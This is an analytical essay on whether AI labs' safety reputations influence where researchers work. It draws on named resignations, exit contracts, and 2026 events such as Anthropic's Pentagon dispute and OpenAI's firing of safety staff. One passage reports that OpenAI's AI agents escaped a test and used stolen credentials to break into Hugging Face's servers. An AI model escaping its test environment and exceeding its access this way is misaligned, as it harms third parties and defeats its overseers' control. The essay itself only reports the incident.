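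Jacob Coxon is a much more important case because he worked on making models more capable, not on safety. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data, first at OpenAI and then, in 2026, at Anthropic, which he considered the more cautious of the two, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). The commercial case for the talent motive depends on capability researchers like him, who take a lab's caution into account when they change jobs.

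The evidence that Coxon joined Anthropic because of its safety reputation is weak. A news agency reported his opinion of the company but did not quote him saying that this was why he moved. He also resigned that September, after less than a year, and decided to leave the industry. He still thought Anthropic's efforts were genuine, but he had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

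If Anthropic's reputation did attract Coxon, it also attracted someone who expected the company to keep its word. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reported for the Associated Press that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees responded in agreement. A lab that recruits through its safety reputation will tend to hire the people most likely to resign publicly when they feel it has fallen short. That could give labs another reason to keep funding safety research, or give a cynical lab a reason to hire people who care less about safety.

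Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, was among those who agreed with Coxon, but he stayed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans in the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for controlling systems that surpass human abilities. He and Coxon seem to have disagreed much less about the danger than about what a person who sees it should do.

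Fortune (2026) reported in September that some researchers who had left were asking former colleagues to consider whether they still wanted to work on a technology that could cause a catastrophe. This appeal doesn't direct anyone to a safer lab. If it worked, every frontier lab would lose people, and perhaps the most safety-minded lab would lose the most.

### Choosing Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had led a research team at the large charitable funder Open Philanthropy, gave the clearest reason for being drawn to a particular lab. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published in November 2025, he explained that he was going to help design Claude's character and the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He wrote that he was more comfortable joining Anthropic than he would have been joining certain rivals, because he thought better of its approach to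 safety and found its views and values closer to his own.

This was more a condition of his going than the main attraction. His central reason was that the job might be his best way to help the arrival of advanced AI go well, and he thought his background suited it. He also wanted to see frontier AI development up close after years of writing about it from a distance. He was unsure he had made the right decision.

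Carlsmith had this preference despite a very bleak view of the company. He put the probability that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future in double digits, and thought no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He believed Anthropic was good for the world on balance, but would have considered working there even if it were not, provided his own work did good. A company's safety reputation can therefore be good enough to recruit someone who thinks the company may help cause human extinction, because he is comparing it with other labs and not holding it to a high absolute standard.

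Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can make AI models fail, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025 after seven years at Google. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) gave limits on publishing as a reason for leaving. He believed research on security flaws in machine learning should be open by default, but said DeepMind's leaders had made it increasingly hard to get papers approved. He praised his colleagues and immediate managers and blamed only the leadership.

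He then chose between Anthropic, a new security non-profit and a university post. He gave three reasons for picking Anthropic:

1. At a company that trains large models, he could influence their design before release.
2. He was better at technical work than at supervising other people's.
3. He could reverse the decision easily, by leaving after two months if it went badly.

All three reasons explain why he went to a frontier lab, but they would have applied equally to OpenAI. He discussed Anthropic's attitude to safety when he answered the obvious objection that he was leaving one big lab because it had obstructed his research, and joining another. He was fairly confident that people at Anthropic shared his safety concerns and would let him work on them. They also agreed with him that labs should publish safety research because safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage.

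Carlini had spent well over twenty hours talking to the company's staff, from co-founders to junior researchers, rather than simply trusting its reputation. He admitted that he had received assurances that others might not get. Few candidates can investigate an employer so thoroughly. An engineer with two offers and two weeks to decide has to rely much more on what people say about the lab, so reputation could matter more to the thousands who never publish their reasons than to the few who do.

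Carlini did not expect full AGI within two or three years, and he planned to reconsider everything if it began to look possible. He wanted freedom to do useful security research more than he wanted a lab that would protect the world from superintelligence, two aims that safety-minded people often conflate. Anthropic offered both, but he would probably have turned it down if it had restricted his publications, however sincerely its leaders worried about extinction.

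Moves from Anthropic to other labs get less attention. In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) wrote that he resigned from Anthropic on 19 September 2025 and joined Google DeepMind after a week's break. He had moved from theoretical physics to AI mostly because he wanted a field with more chances for young people. Such ordinary motives are probably common among the technical staff in SignalFire's and Zeki's data.

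### Defending work at a lab with a worse reputation

Safety-minded people disagree about whether they should prefer the safest lab. Carlsmith thought several people he knew were right to work at institutions he considered much more likely than Anthropic to do harm overall. He also worried that Anthropic was absorbing too much of the field's talent. This could encourage groupthink, make people reluctant to criticise the company, and leave governments, non-profits and other AI companies short of people who would be more useful there. He joined anyway, and said he was accepting this downside.

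A researcher who wants to reduce risk may have reason to join a lab with a worse safety reputation. Suppose that a careless lab adds 10 percentage points to the risk of a disaster and a careful one adds 4. Suppose also that one more safety researcher could remove 1% of the careless lab's added risk or 2% of the careful lab's, because the careful lab's managers listen. The researcher would reduce the total risk by 0.10 percentage points at the careless lab and by 0.08 at the careful one. Someone who cared only about reducing risk would choose the careless lab, partly because of its bad reputation. Slightly different numbers would favor the careful lab.

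Brundage made a related point when he left OpenAI. He thought no lab was ready for AGI, but he told readers that in most cases they should still consider working at OpenAI, since few jobs would let them have as much impact. Dylan Scandinaro presumably reasoned similarly when he moved there from Anthropic. In 2026 Paul Christiano, OpenAI's former head of alignment, joined the company's board. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reported that he saw a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the near future. Although he joined as a director rather than an employee, he clearly didn't think safety researchers should keep away from OpenAI.

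These researchers care a great deal about safety, but a lab's safety reputation is a poor predictor of where they go. If many researchers think as they do, a lab with a poor reputation can still hire some good safety staff, provided it convinces them it will listen. Such a lab then needs its safety budget to fund a credible post with real authority more than an admired research programme.

### How many statements pass the test

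The table sorts the statements of 12 people who explained a move. Coxon has two rows because he changed employers and then left the industry. A dash means neither the person's statement nor reports of it gave a reason or next job.

| Person | Employer they left | Reason for leaving | Reason for choosing the next job | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | OpenAI | Safety neglected, too little computing power | To continue the same research | Anthropic |
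| Schulman | OpenAI | None about safety | Alignment work and colleagues | Anthropic |
| Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Lost confidence in its conduct | – | Non-profit |
| Brundage | OpenAI | No lab ready, limits on publishing | Independence | Independent work |
| Adler | OpenAI | Race to AGI too dangerous | – | Independent work |
| Campbell | OpenAI | Safety commitments abandoned | – | Non-profit |
| Hitzig | OpenAI | Advertising, manipulation of users | – | – |
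| Robinson | OpenAI | Culture not careful enough | – | – |
| Coxon | OpenAI | – | Considered Anthropic more cautious | Anthropic |
| Coxon | Anthropic | Labs racing to superintelligence | – | Left the industry |
| Sharma | Anthropic | Hard to act on values | Writing and community work | Outside AI |
| Carlini | Google DeepMind | Limits on publishing | Influence on models, staff who care about safety | Anthropic |
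| Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy | – | Suitable role, attitude to safety | Anthropic |

Only Carlsmith and Carlini said publicly that a lab's approach to safety helped them choose it. Coxon also counts if his opinion of Anthropic was a reason for his move. Leike can be included only by inferring this motive from his criticism of OpenAI, and Schulman only by treating an interest in alignment as an interest in the lab's reputation for safety. The total is therefore two on a strict reading and five on a generous one.

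When they moved, none of the 12 researchers gave both of the usual reasons, that they left one lab because it was unsafe and chose another because it was safer. Carlini left over publishing, and Carlsmith came from a funder. Leike's behaviour fits the usual explanation best, but he didn't say he chose his new lab because it was safer.

Nine of the 12 criticised a lab's behaviour when they left or afterwards, counting Sharma's mild remarks but not Carlini's complaint about publishing. Of those nine, only Leike is known to have joined another frontier lab. Six took up work outside the labs, and Hitzig's and Robinson's next jobs were not reported. If Hitzig and Sharma are excluded because their complaints were the furthest from AI risk, Leike is still the only one of the remaining seven known to have joined another frontier lab.

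This is weaker evidence against the talent motive than it looks, because people who leave the industry are much freer to criticise it. Suppose that 40 researchers leave their labs over safety, and that half join safer rivals and half leave the industry. If 10% of the first group and 50% of the second publish a criticism, 10 of the 12 published critics will have left the industry. A reader who counted only published statements would conclude that hardly anyone moves to a safer lab, even though half of the 40 researchers did.

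Selection also works in the other direction, because people who move to a lab with a good reputation have an attractive reason to write about. This is part of the reason all five moves to a frontier lab in the table were to Anthropic. The table can show what sorts of reasons people give, but not how common each reason is among researchers.

The evidence also includes little about capability researchers. Of the five recruits, only Coxon worked purely on making models better. Carlini studied security, Carlsmith is a philosopher, and Leike and Schulman moved to do alignment research.

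### Contracts and silence

Until May 2024, a polite farewell from an employee leaving OpenAI was almost worthless as evidence. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, revealed that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for many were worth millions of dollars. Altman said that the company had never taken anyone's shares back and that the clause embarrassed him. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms and told most former employees that it would not enforce them.

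Ilya Sutskever announced his departure from OpenAI a few days before Piper's report, writing that he was confident the company would build safe and beneficial AGI. The next month he founded a rival, Safe Superintelligence, and promised to shield it from short-term commercial pressure. He may have been sincere both times, but founding a rival is better evidence of his views than what he wrote when he left.

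Schulman praised OpenAI's support for alignment in August 2024, after the company had withdrawn the agreements, so the threat of losing his shares can't explain the praise. He may still have been protecting friendships or the value of any shares he held. But his denial that he left over safety is more credible than it would have been in April, and anyone who counts him among the researchers who did needs a reason to discount it.

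Kokotajlo had refused to sign, and expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, though he eventually kept them. His refusal is some of the strongest evidence on this subject that a researcher cared about OpenAI's conduct, because someone indifferent to it would hardly have risked so much. But it shows what he would give up for the freedom to criticise the company, not what he or anyone else would give up to work at a safer lab.

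Anthropic also had non-disparagement agreements, which it kept secret. Carlsmith called this bad, and noted that the company had stopped using them and no longer enforced the old ones. He also thought that a public comment by co-founder Sam McCandlish had at first been misleading about them. The shortage of complaints from people who left Anthropic in its early years is therefore weaker evidence that they were content than it seems, though few people were leaving then anyway.

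Ordinary confidentiality agreements still limit what evidence researchers can share. Sharma wrote that he had described the pressures at Anthropic in more detail in two internal documents, one of them about strengthening the company's safety mission through transparency and accountability. He was free to criticise Anthropic, but confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing the documents as he wanted to, which may be why his letter seemed so vague to outsiders.

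In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for more openness and better protection for whistleblowers, Bennett and Hudgins reported for PBS. One of its writers was William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI that February, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence* (2024). The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Unhappy employees who stay at a lab have the most to lose by talking, and the public record contains very little from them.

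### Shares and new employers

According to 凤凰网, some readers of Robinson's essay demanded that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. Commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, joked about people who discover their morals once they are rich. Others replied that people without money don't dare to speak, and that a rich person's warning can still be true.

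Both groups had a point. A researcher who leaves OpenAI but keeps shares in it loses money if their criticism hurts the company, so harsh statements from shareholders are, if anything, more believable. But wealth also affects what people do next. A researcher with $10 million can leave the industry, while a colleague who joined last year and has a mortgage may have to choose between labs. Most of the well-known critics could afford to stop working at frontier labs, so their choices could be a poor guide to what less wealthy researchers with the same worries do.

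New employers also influence what researchers say. Carlsmith showed his essay to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, and the company would have to approve anything he wrote specifically about his work there. He could otherwise write freely, and he severely criticized Anthropic in the essay, so there is little sign that the company softened it. Carlini published a much shorter version of the explanation he had given his colleagues and kept his detailed complaints about DeepMind private.

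Carlsmith also acknowledged that his Anthropic shares could bias him, and planned to arrange his finances so he could afford to leave. A commenter asked why someone helping to decide how Claude should behave would accept shares. An Anthropic employee replied that the shares had little effect on their own decisions, and that friends and workplace distort a person's views far more. Another reader pointed out that people often don't notice what influences them.

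Few researchers would announce that they had changed labs for the money, and a safety reason sounds much better. Suppose that 30% of the people who join Anthropic do so mainly because of safety, that 80% of them say so, and that 40% of the others say so too. Among 100 recruits, 24 would give safety as their reason truthfully and 28 would give it although something else mattered more. Hearing a recruit give this reason would raise the probability that it was true from 30% to only about 46%. (These percentages are invented, but the second group needn't be lying, since people can sincerely misjudge their own motives.)

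Most researchers who left have given no public reason. When Kokotajlo estimated in 2024 that about half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had gone, he could not speak for all of them and only suspected that they shared his concerns, even though he had worked with them and was better placed than almost anyone outside the company to know their reasons.

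## What happened after a lab's safety standing changed

Most researchers never explain why they changed jobs, but the timing of their moves can still be evidence of their reasons. If a safety reputation attracts talent, damage to it should lead more people to leave a lab and more candidates to turn it down, and an improvement should do the opposite. Economists call this kind of comparison a natural experiment. They look at how people behaved before and after an event that changed their situation but was not arranged for research.

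At least eight events since 2023 could have changed what safety researchers thought of OpenAI or Anthropic.

| Date | Lab | Event | Likely effect on safety standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | OpenAI | The board fires Sam Altman, who returns within days | Worse |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | The superalignment team closes and a broken promise becomes public | Worse |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | The mission alignment team closes | Slightly worse |
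| February 2026 | Anthropic | The company drops a pledge to halt development if it can't control the risks | Worse |
| February and March 2026 | Anthropic | The company refuses the US Defense Department's terms | Better |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Safety teams move under the head of a combined research and safety group | Unclear |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | The company dismisses three safety staff | Worse |
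| November 2026 | Anthropic | The company lists its shares amid protests from safety advocates | Worse |

### The board crisis at OpenAI

When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, the staff rebelled. He soon got his job back, and three board members who focused on AGI safety lost their seats. Kokotajlo told Goldman that this "sort of sealed the deal" and that the company was increasingly marginalising people who worked mainly on AGI safety.

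In the list of named moves, nobody left OpenAI between early 2021 and the crisis. Four people left in the six months after it: Saunders in February 2024, Kokotajlo in April, and Sutskever and Leike in May. Ten more had left by the end of November. We would expect this if researchers respond to a lab's safety standing, but none of the other seven events was followed by such a clear run of departures.

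Some of these people might have left anyway. Kokotajlo had started to consider leaving before the crisis and regretted not going sooner. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman and never returned to work afterwards, so he had a strong reason to leave whatever the dispute was about. Journalists also became much more interested in OpenAI's safety staff after the crisis, and may have missed earlier departures.

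An analyst who stopped counting after three months would have found only Saunders. Researchers may need longer to finish projects, receive shares or find another job, but the longer they take, the more other events could influence their decisions.

The crisis probably didn't damage OpenAI's standing with everyone. Employees who had wanted Altman back may have felt more loyal to the company after he returned. If safety researchers became more likely to leave and other staff became less likely to, the company's overall retention rate could have stayed the same.

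### The promise of computing power

OpenAI announced its superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything close to this. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that executives routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team's share was about 1% or 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

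OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of the total in the fourth. Under the last reading, 1% or 2% in the first year would have kept OpenAI on schedule, but it closed the team before the larger share was due. Vague promises like this can help a lab recruit because they improve its reputation immediately and require little of it until it has to keep them.

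The team knew about the shortage long before the public did. Five of Kahn's sources said it got worse after the board crisis, and sources also told him that Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to win the team its share. Another source said the problem had existed from the beginning. Either way, OpenAI's standing with its own safety researchers had probably been falling for months by May 2024, but most outside candidates learned of the broken promise only then. A study of departures would therefore need to start earlier than a study of hiring.

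The resignations also helped damage OpenAI's reputation. Leike complained publicly about computing power four days before Kahn's article appeared. OpenAI closed the team after he and Sutskever resigned, and told the roughly 25 remaining members that it would reassign them. An analyst who treats May 2024 as a sudden fall in standing and counts Leike among the people it drove away reverses cause and effect.

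Some of those 25 people might have left even if they thought OpenAI was responsible, because the closure ended their work as a team. The company was also launching GPT-4o that month (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*), and it faced the scandals over its exit contracts and the Johansson-like voice. Any of these could have affected somebody's decision.

Some observers doubted that closing the team was bad for safety. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes considered the case for putting these researchers in the main research division, though he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. OpenAI also created a safety and security committee that May, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. But it had also moved Aleksander Madry out of his preparedness job. A former senior employee told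 Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only safety leader there with any real power (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*).

In 2025, the year after its worst known losses of safety researchers, OpenAI hired 5.7 technical staff for every one who left, by Zeki's count. Whatever drove away nearly half of its AGI safety group didn't stop the company from expanding. It might have hired even faster with a better reputation, though, and only figures from before the board crisis could show whether its appeal had weakened.

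### Two reorganisations in 2026

OpenAI's closure of its mission alignment team in February 2026 was a much smaller event. Platformer reported that OpenAI had created the team in 2024 to promote its stated mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. TechCrunch, in a passage quoted on the website Ftrain, described the team's job as communicating that mission to the public and to employees. Closing the team probably had little effect on technical safety research, and many researchers may have paid no attention.

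Joshua Achiam, who had led the team, resigned five months later. Even if all his former colleagues stayed, that would be weak evidence about reputation, because an event this small would probably not make many people change employers.

Safety researchers were already leaving OpenAI for Anthropic before the events of February. On 15 January, Brandom (2026) wrote in *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* that Anthropic was still pulling alignment researchers away from OpenAI, most recently Andrea Vallone. That same week, OpenAI was hiring senior technical people from Thinking Machines. Anyone who counts moves only from February onward could therefore easily attribute an existing pattern to that month's events.

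OpenAI merged safety and research under Mia Glaese in July 2026. Stan counted this as the second time in less than two years that the company had made its safety organisation report to a research leader. Some researchers may have thought the merger would weaken safety work, and others that it would bring the work closer to the people building the models. It is hard to say what the reputation theory predicts here without knowing which view was more common.

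Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left as part of the reorganisation, so his exit doesn't count as a response to it. Lilian Weng, his predecessor, rejoined OpenAI later that month. These two moves by prominent safety leaders are little evidence of a clear change in the company's appeal, especially since Weng returned to do mostly capability research.

OpenAI had a much more visible safety problem that July. According to Chan, the company revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In August, OpenAI halted the training of its latest models for two weeks, then resumed under tighter controls, The Straits Times reported. The reorganisation may therefore not explain who left or stayed that autumn, since the break-in might have prompted some researchers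 to leave and the pause might have reassured others.

### The dismissals of October 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had also asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

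*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) summarises the separate posts in which the three described their firings. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's stated reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to it for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove the access when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety above its short-term corporate interests.

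In a joint letter on 8 October, they denied leaking concerns to The Information about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model, and denied improper dealings with METR. They said the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak, and worried that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

OpenAI replied that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the break-in. In its public statement, it also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". But it gave no details of what any of the researchers had done, so outsiders can't judge which account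 is right.

The effect on hiring depends on which account other researchers believe. Those who think OpenAI dismissed people for cooperating with an outside safety group have a reason to avoid the company, while those who accept OpenAI's version may see an ordinary breach of confidentiality, which most employers would punish.

The dismissals are too recent to show much about departures. David Robinson also left OpenAI that autumn, but his published complaint was mainly about how the company released products. If the dismissals led safety researchers to look for other jobs but made them afraid to say why, a count based on public statements would miss them.

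### Anthropic drops a pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety charter a promise to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks. According to The Straits Times, the company argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and everyone would be less safe.

Anthropic's change is in one respect a better test than a team closure, because it removed a promise without ending anyone's project. If researchers had joined Anthropic because of that promise, some should have left when it was dropped, but there was no reported wave of resignations that spring. Dylan Scandinaro's move to OpenAI doesn't count as a response to the change, because Altman announced it on 3 February and the two must have been talking before then.

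Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 and resigned that September. He either joined after Anthropic had dropped the pledge, still thinking it the more cautious company, or joined before and stayed for months after the change. The loss of the pledge wasn't enough by itself to deter him from working there, though it may have contributed to his decision to leave.

The muted response could mean that researchers don't care much about formal commitments. But some may have accepted Anthropic's argument, so its standing with them hardly fell. Others may have thought less of the company but still preferred it to OpenAI. A researcher choosing between the two labs compares their reputations, and no rival was offering a stronger promise to stop.

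### The dispute with the Defense Department

In the same month, Anthropic's reputation rose sharply with a different audience. Its contracts prohibited the use of its models for mass surveillance or in lethal autonomous weapons, which can decide to attack without human intervention. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, demanded that the company remove these restrictions by 27 February. Fortune (2026) described the approaching deadline as perhaps the biggest crisis in Anthropic's history, but Amodei refused to remove them.

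President Trump then ordered an end to Anthropic's government contracts. Within hours, OpenAI had its own agreement with the Pentagon (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*). The administration declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally used for companies from hostile countries. Anthropic sued, but an appeals court upheld the designation in September (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The judges had split two to one, and in October the company asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

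Anthropic's refusal should have been a more convincing signal than a pledge, because it put business at risk. The writer Scott Alexander estimated that defence contracts made up perhaps 5% of Anthropic's business, according to Semafor's *Anthropic’s popularity surges amid Pentagon rift* (2026). The designation could also stop Anthropic from working with other defence contractors.

The Wall Street Journal's report, Bobrowsky (2026), *Anthropic's standoff with the Pentagon shakes up AI talent race*, found that the dispute had given Anthropic a "momentary advantage" over rival labs in hiring. At least two senior people had resigned from OpenAI, including Max Schwarzer, a vice-president of research who went to Anthropic, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics hardware.

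Schwarzer is potentially the more important of the two because he held a general research role. When he announced his move, he wrote that many of the people he most trusted and respected had joined Anthropic over the previous couple of years, according to the Journal's report, as copied on a blog by Low (2026). His statement is at least partly about colleagues, and the moves it describes began long before the dispute.

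Schwarzer also announced his move within about a week of OpenAI's agreement, and senior appointments usually take longer than that to arrange. When OpenAI hired Barret Zoph and two of his colleagues from Thinking Machines in January, OpenAI executive Fidji Simo said the deal had been "in the works for several weeks", Fortune reported. Schwarzer could have been talking to Anthropic before the dispute became public, and the dispute may only have settled his decision or affected when he announced it.

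Kalinowski's reasons are clearer. She objected to surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and to weapons that kill without human authorisation, and thought OpenAI had not deliberated enough about either. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) called her a senior member of the robotics team. The Decoder (2026) first described her as head of hardware and robotics, but later clarified that she was not a researcher and did not lead robotics engineering. Her resignation is good evidence that OpenAI's conduct led her to leave, but not that Anthropic's attracted her, since she did not announce a move there.

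Other employees supported Anthropic without moving there. More than 100 workers at Google asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for similar limits on military use of its Gemini models (Fortune, 2026). In March, employees of Google and OpenAI backed Anthropic's lawsuit (Nolan, 2026). They evidently admired what Anthropic had done but preferred to try to change their own employers, or at least had other reasons to stay. This kind of pressure could lead a rival to respond to its employees' ethical concerns even if nobody changes jobs.

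There are no published figures for applications, offers or moves in the weeks around the dispute. In The Washington Post's *Anthropic’s fight with the Pentagon made Claude hugely popular*, the investor Roy Bahat said that "this month, Anthropic wins the vibe check with talent". That was his impression, and he limited it to one month.

The restrictions also had little to do with the risk of AI systems escaping human control, which most safety researchers at the labs study. An engineer who opposes domestic surveillance may have no opinion about alignment. If the dispute did help Anthropic hire, it would show that researchers respond to a company's principles, but a lab could earn that goodwill without funding any alignment research.

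### Hiring while safety advocates turned away

By the time Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, prominent safety advocates had openly broken with it. More than 100 people gathered outside its headquarters that day to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon was one of the speakers. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler said that "many researchers I know" thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

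Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company had tried to create a "race to the top" on safety and still held to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre of its systems.

Hiring held up throughout the year, at least in total. About half of the 5,300 people who worked at Anthropic in September had joined since January. The pledge ended during that period, and Coxon resigned at the end of it. The listing is too recent to have affected many hires, but relations with the safety movement were already worsening.

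This doesn't prove that reputation has no effect. Suppose that a typical candidate valued Anthropic's safety standing at $0.3 million a year in January and $0.1 million in September, while the shares they expected to receive became worth $0.5 million a year more. Working there would have become $0.3 million a year more attractive overall, and hiring would have grown easier. The damage to its reputation would still have cost the company $0.2 million per recruit. (These figures are invented.)

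Recruits may also judge Anthropic differently from the activists outside its offices. A machine-learning engineer at a large software company may have heard about the Defense Department dispute but never read a safety advocate's criticism. Anthropic's reputation improved in 2026 for that engineer. Safety researchers are more likely to follow the arguments over its pledge and its work on self-improving AI, so hiring might decline only among them. They are too few for that to change total hiring much.

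According to Nolan, most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Anthropic's safety reputation may therefore have mattered most when the company was small and had no product, and mattered less once it could offer fame and valuable shares. If so, Anthropic could now lose some of its standing with safety advocates and still fill thousands of jobs. Hiring would then give it less reason to fund safety research, though it might still want the research for other reasons, or need it to attract a few people whom money alone wouldn't persuade.

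### A study that would settle more

A better study would compare safety researchers with other technical staff, both at the affected lab and at rival labs, before and after each event. The table illustrates this with invented figures for the share of each group that leaves in six months.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers, affected lab | 10% | 25% | +15 points |
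| Safety researchers, rival labs | 8% | 11% | +3 points |
| Other technical staff, affected lab | 10% | 14% | +4 points |
| Other technical staff, rival labs | 9% | 10% | +1 point |

Departures of safety researchers rose by 15 points at the affected lab and by 3 points at its rivals, a difference in differences of 12 points. Subtracting the rivals' increase removes the effect of causes that applied to safety researchers everywhere, such as hiring by a new non-profit. Among other technical staff, departures rose by 4 points at the affected lab and by 1 point at its rivals, a difference of 3 points.

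One more subtraction gives a triple difference:

(15 − 3) − (4 − 1) = 9 points

This also removes the effect of anything that affected the whole lab, such as a fall in its share price. If nothing else affected only its safety researchers, the remaining 9 points are the event's extra effect on them.

The triple difference could badly understate the commercial effect, though. Suppose the affected lab has 60 safety researchers and 2,000 other technical staff. A 12-point rise in the departure rate among the safety researchers is about 7 extra departures, while a 3-point rise among the other staff is 60. If those 60 people also left because of the lab's conduct, they are most of the staff it lost as a result, but the triple difference subtracts their 3-point rise as if it had other causes. A good study would therefore report the results for each group as well as the difference between them.

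Team closures don't suit this design well because they change safety researchers' jobs and nobody else's. The 9 points could come entirely from people who had lost their projects. Anthropic's pledge and the Defense Department dispute avoid this problem. Another check would be to count how many people leave when a lab closes a team unrelated to safety.

Comparing Anthropic with a rival can also mislead, because the dispute probably improved Anthropic's standing while hurting OpenAI's. If departures fell by 2 points at Anthropic and rose by 3 at OpenAI, the comparison would give an effect of 5 points, more than the change at either company. Moves to and from Google would help separate these effects. If OpenAI's agreement pushed people out, more of them should have gone to Google as well as to Anthropic. More people should have left Google for Anthropic if Anthropic's refusal attracted them.

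The small number of safety researchers is a harder problem to solve. If a lab has 30 of them and each has a 10% chance of leaving within six months, we would expect about three departures, but six or more would happen by chance about one time in 14. So even a doubling of the departure rate at one lab would be weak evidence. With 300 people, a rise from 30 departures to 60 would almost never happen by chance, but no single event is known to have affected that many safety researchers. A study would have to combine data from several events and labs.

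### Missing data and the problem of growth

The labs have most of the necessary records but have not published them. A researcher would need to know what type of work each employee did, when they started and left, whether they resigned, and where they went. Outsiders could piece together some of this from publications and online profiles, but not which offers candidates declined, what competing offers those candidates had, or how many people applied in a given week.

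Declined offers matter because a lab can hire more people without becoming more attractive. Suppose that Anthropic made 200 offers in the three months before the dispute and 100 people accepted, then made 320 offers in the next three months and 160 accepted. Hiring would have risen by 60%, but the acceptance rate would still be 50%, so the company would simply have had more jobs to fill. If 160 people had accepted out of 250 offers, the rate would have risen to 64%, and there would be something for reputation to explain. (Again, these numbers are invented.)

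Even a higher acceptance rate could come from Anthropic's growth rather than its safety reputation. Semafor reported that in the week after Anthropic's refusal, Claude reached the top of Apple's US app chart and many people uninstalled ChatGPT. Quartz described the months that followed as "less a corporate crisis than a coming-out party". Candidates in that period were considering a company that had stood up to the government, but had also become more popular and seemed likely to make them richer.

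Adjusting statistically for growth wouldn't fully solve this, because some of the growth came from customers who admired the refusal, and their money paid for new jobs. Removing the effect of growth would also remove this real, indirect benefit of Anthropic's principles, but leaving growth in would credit those principles with hires that came from Claude being a better product.

Six of the eight events also happened between February and November 2026, so each of them fell within six months of at least one other. Anthropic dropped its pledge and defied the Defense Department in the same month, so any change in its hiring that spring combines the two effects. A cleaner test would need a period with fewer such events, in which a lab's safety standing and its commercial prospects moved in opposite directions, for instance because it delayed a profitable model and lost customers. If the lab's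 acceptance rate rose anyway, commercial growth could not explain the increase.

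## Pay, shares, computing power and research freedom as rival explanations

Anthropic's business and its safety reputation have mostly grown together, so anyone who joined for safety reasons also joined a company whose shares were rising fast. Recruits also got talented colleagues, plenty of computing power and some of the world's best models to work on. Each of these attractions would produce a somewhat different pattern of moves.

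| Cause | Who should move | Where they should go |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Anyone a rival wants, whatever they work on | The highest bidder |
| Expected share gains | All kinds of staff, especially before a stock market listing | Fast-growing private companies |
| Computing power and strong models | People who build or study large models | Whichever labs are ahead |
| Research freedom | People whose employer limits their projects or papers | Labs with looser rules, universities, their own companies |
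| Colleagues | Former teammates of someone who has moved | Wherever that person went |
| Safety reputation | Mainly people who worry about AI risk | A more careful lab, or out of the industry |

### Shares that might multiply

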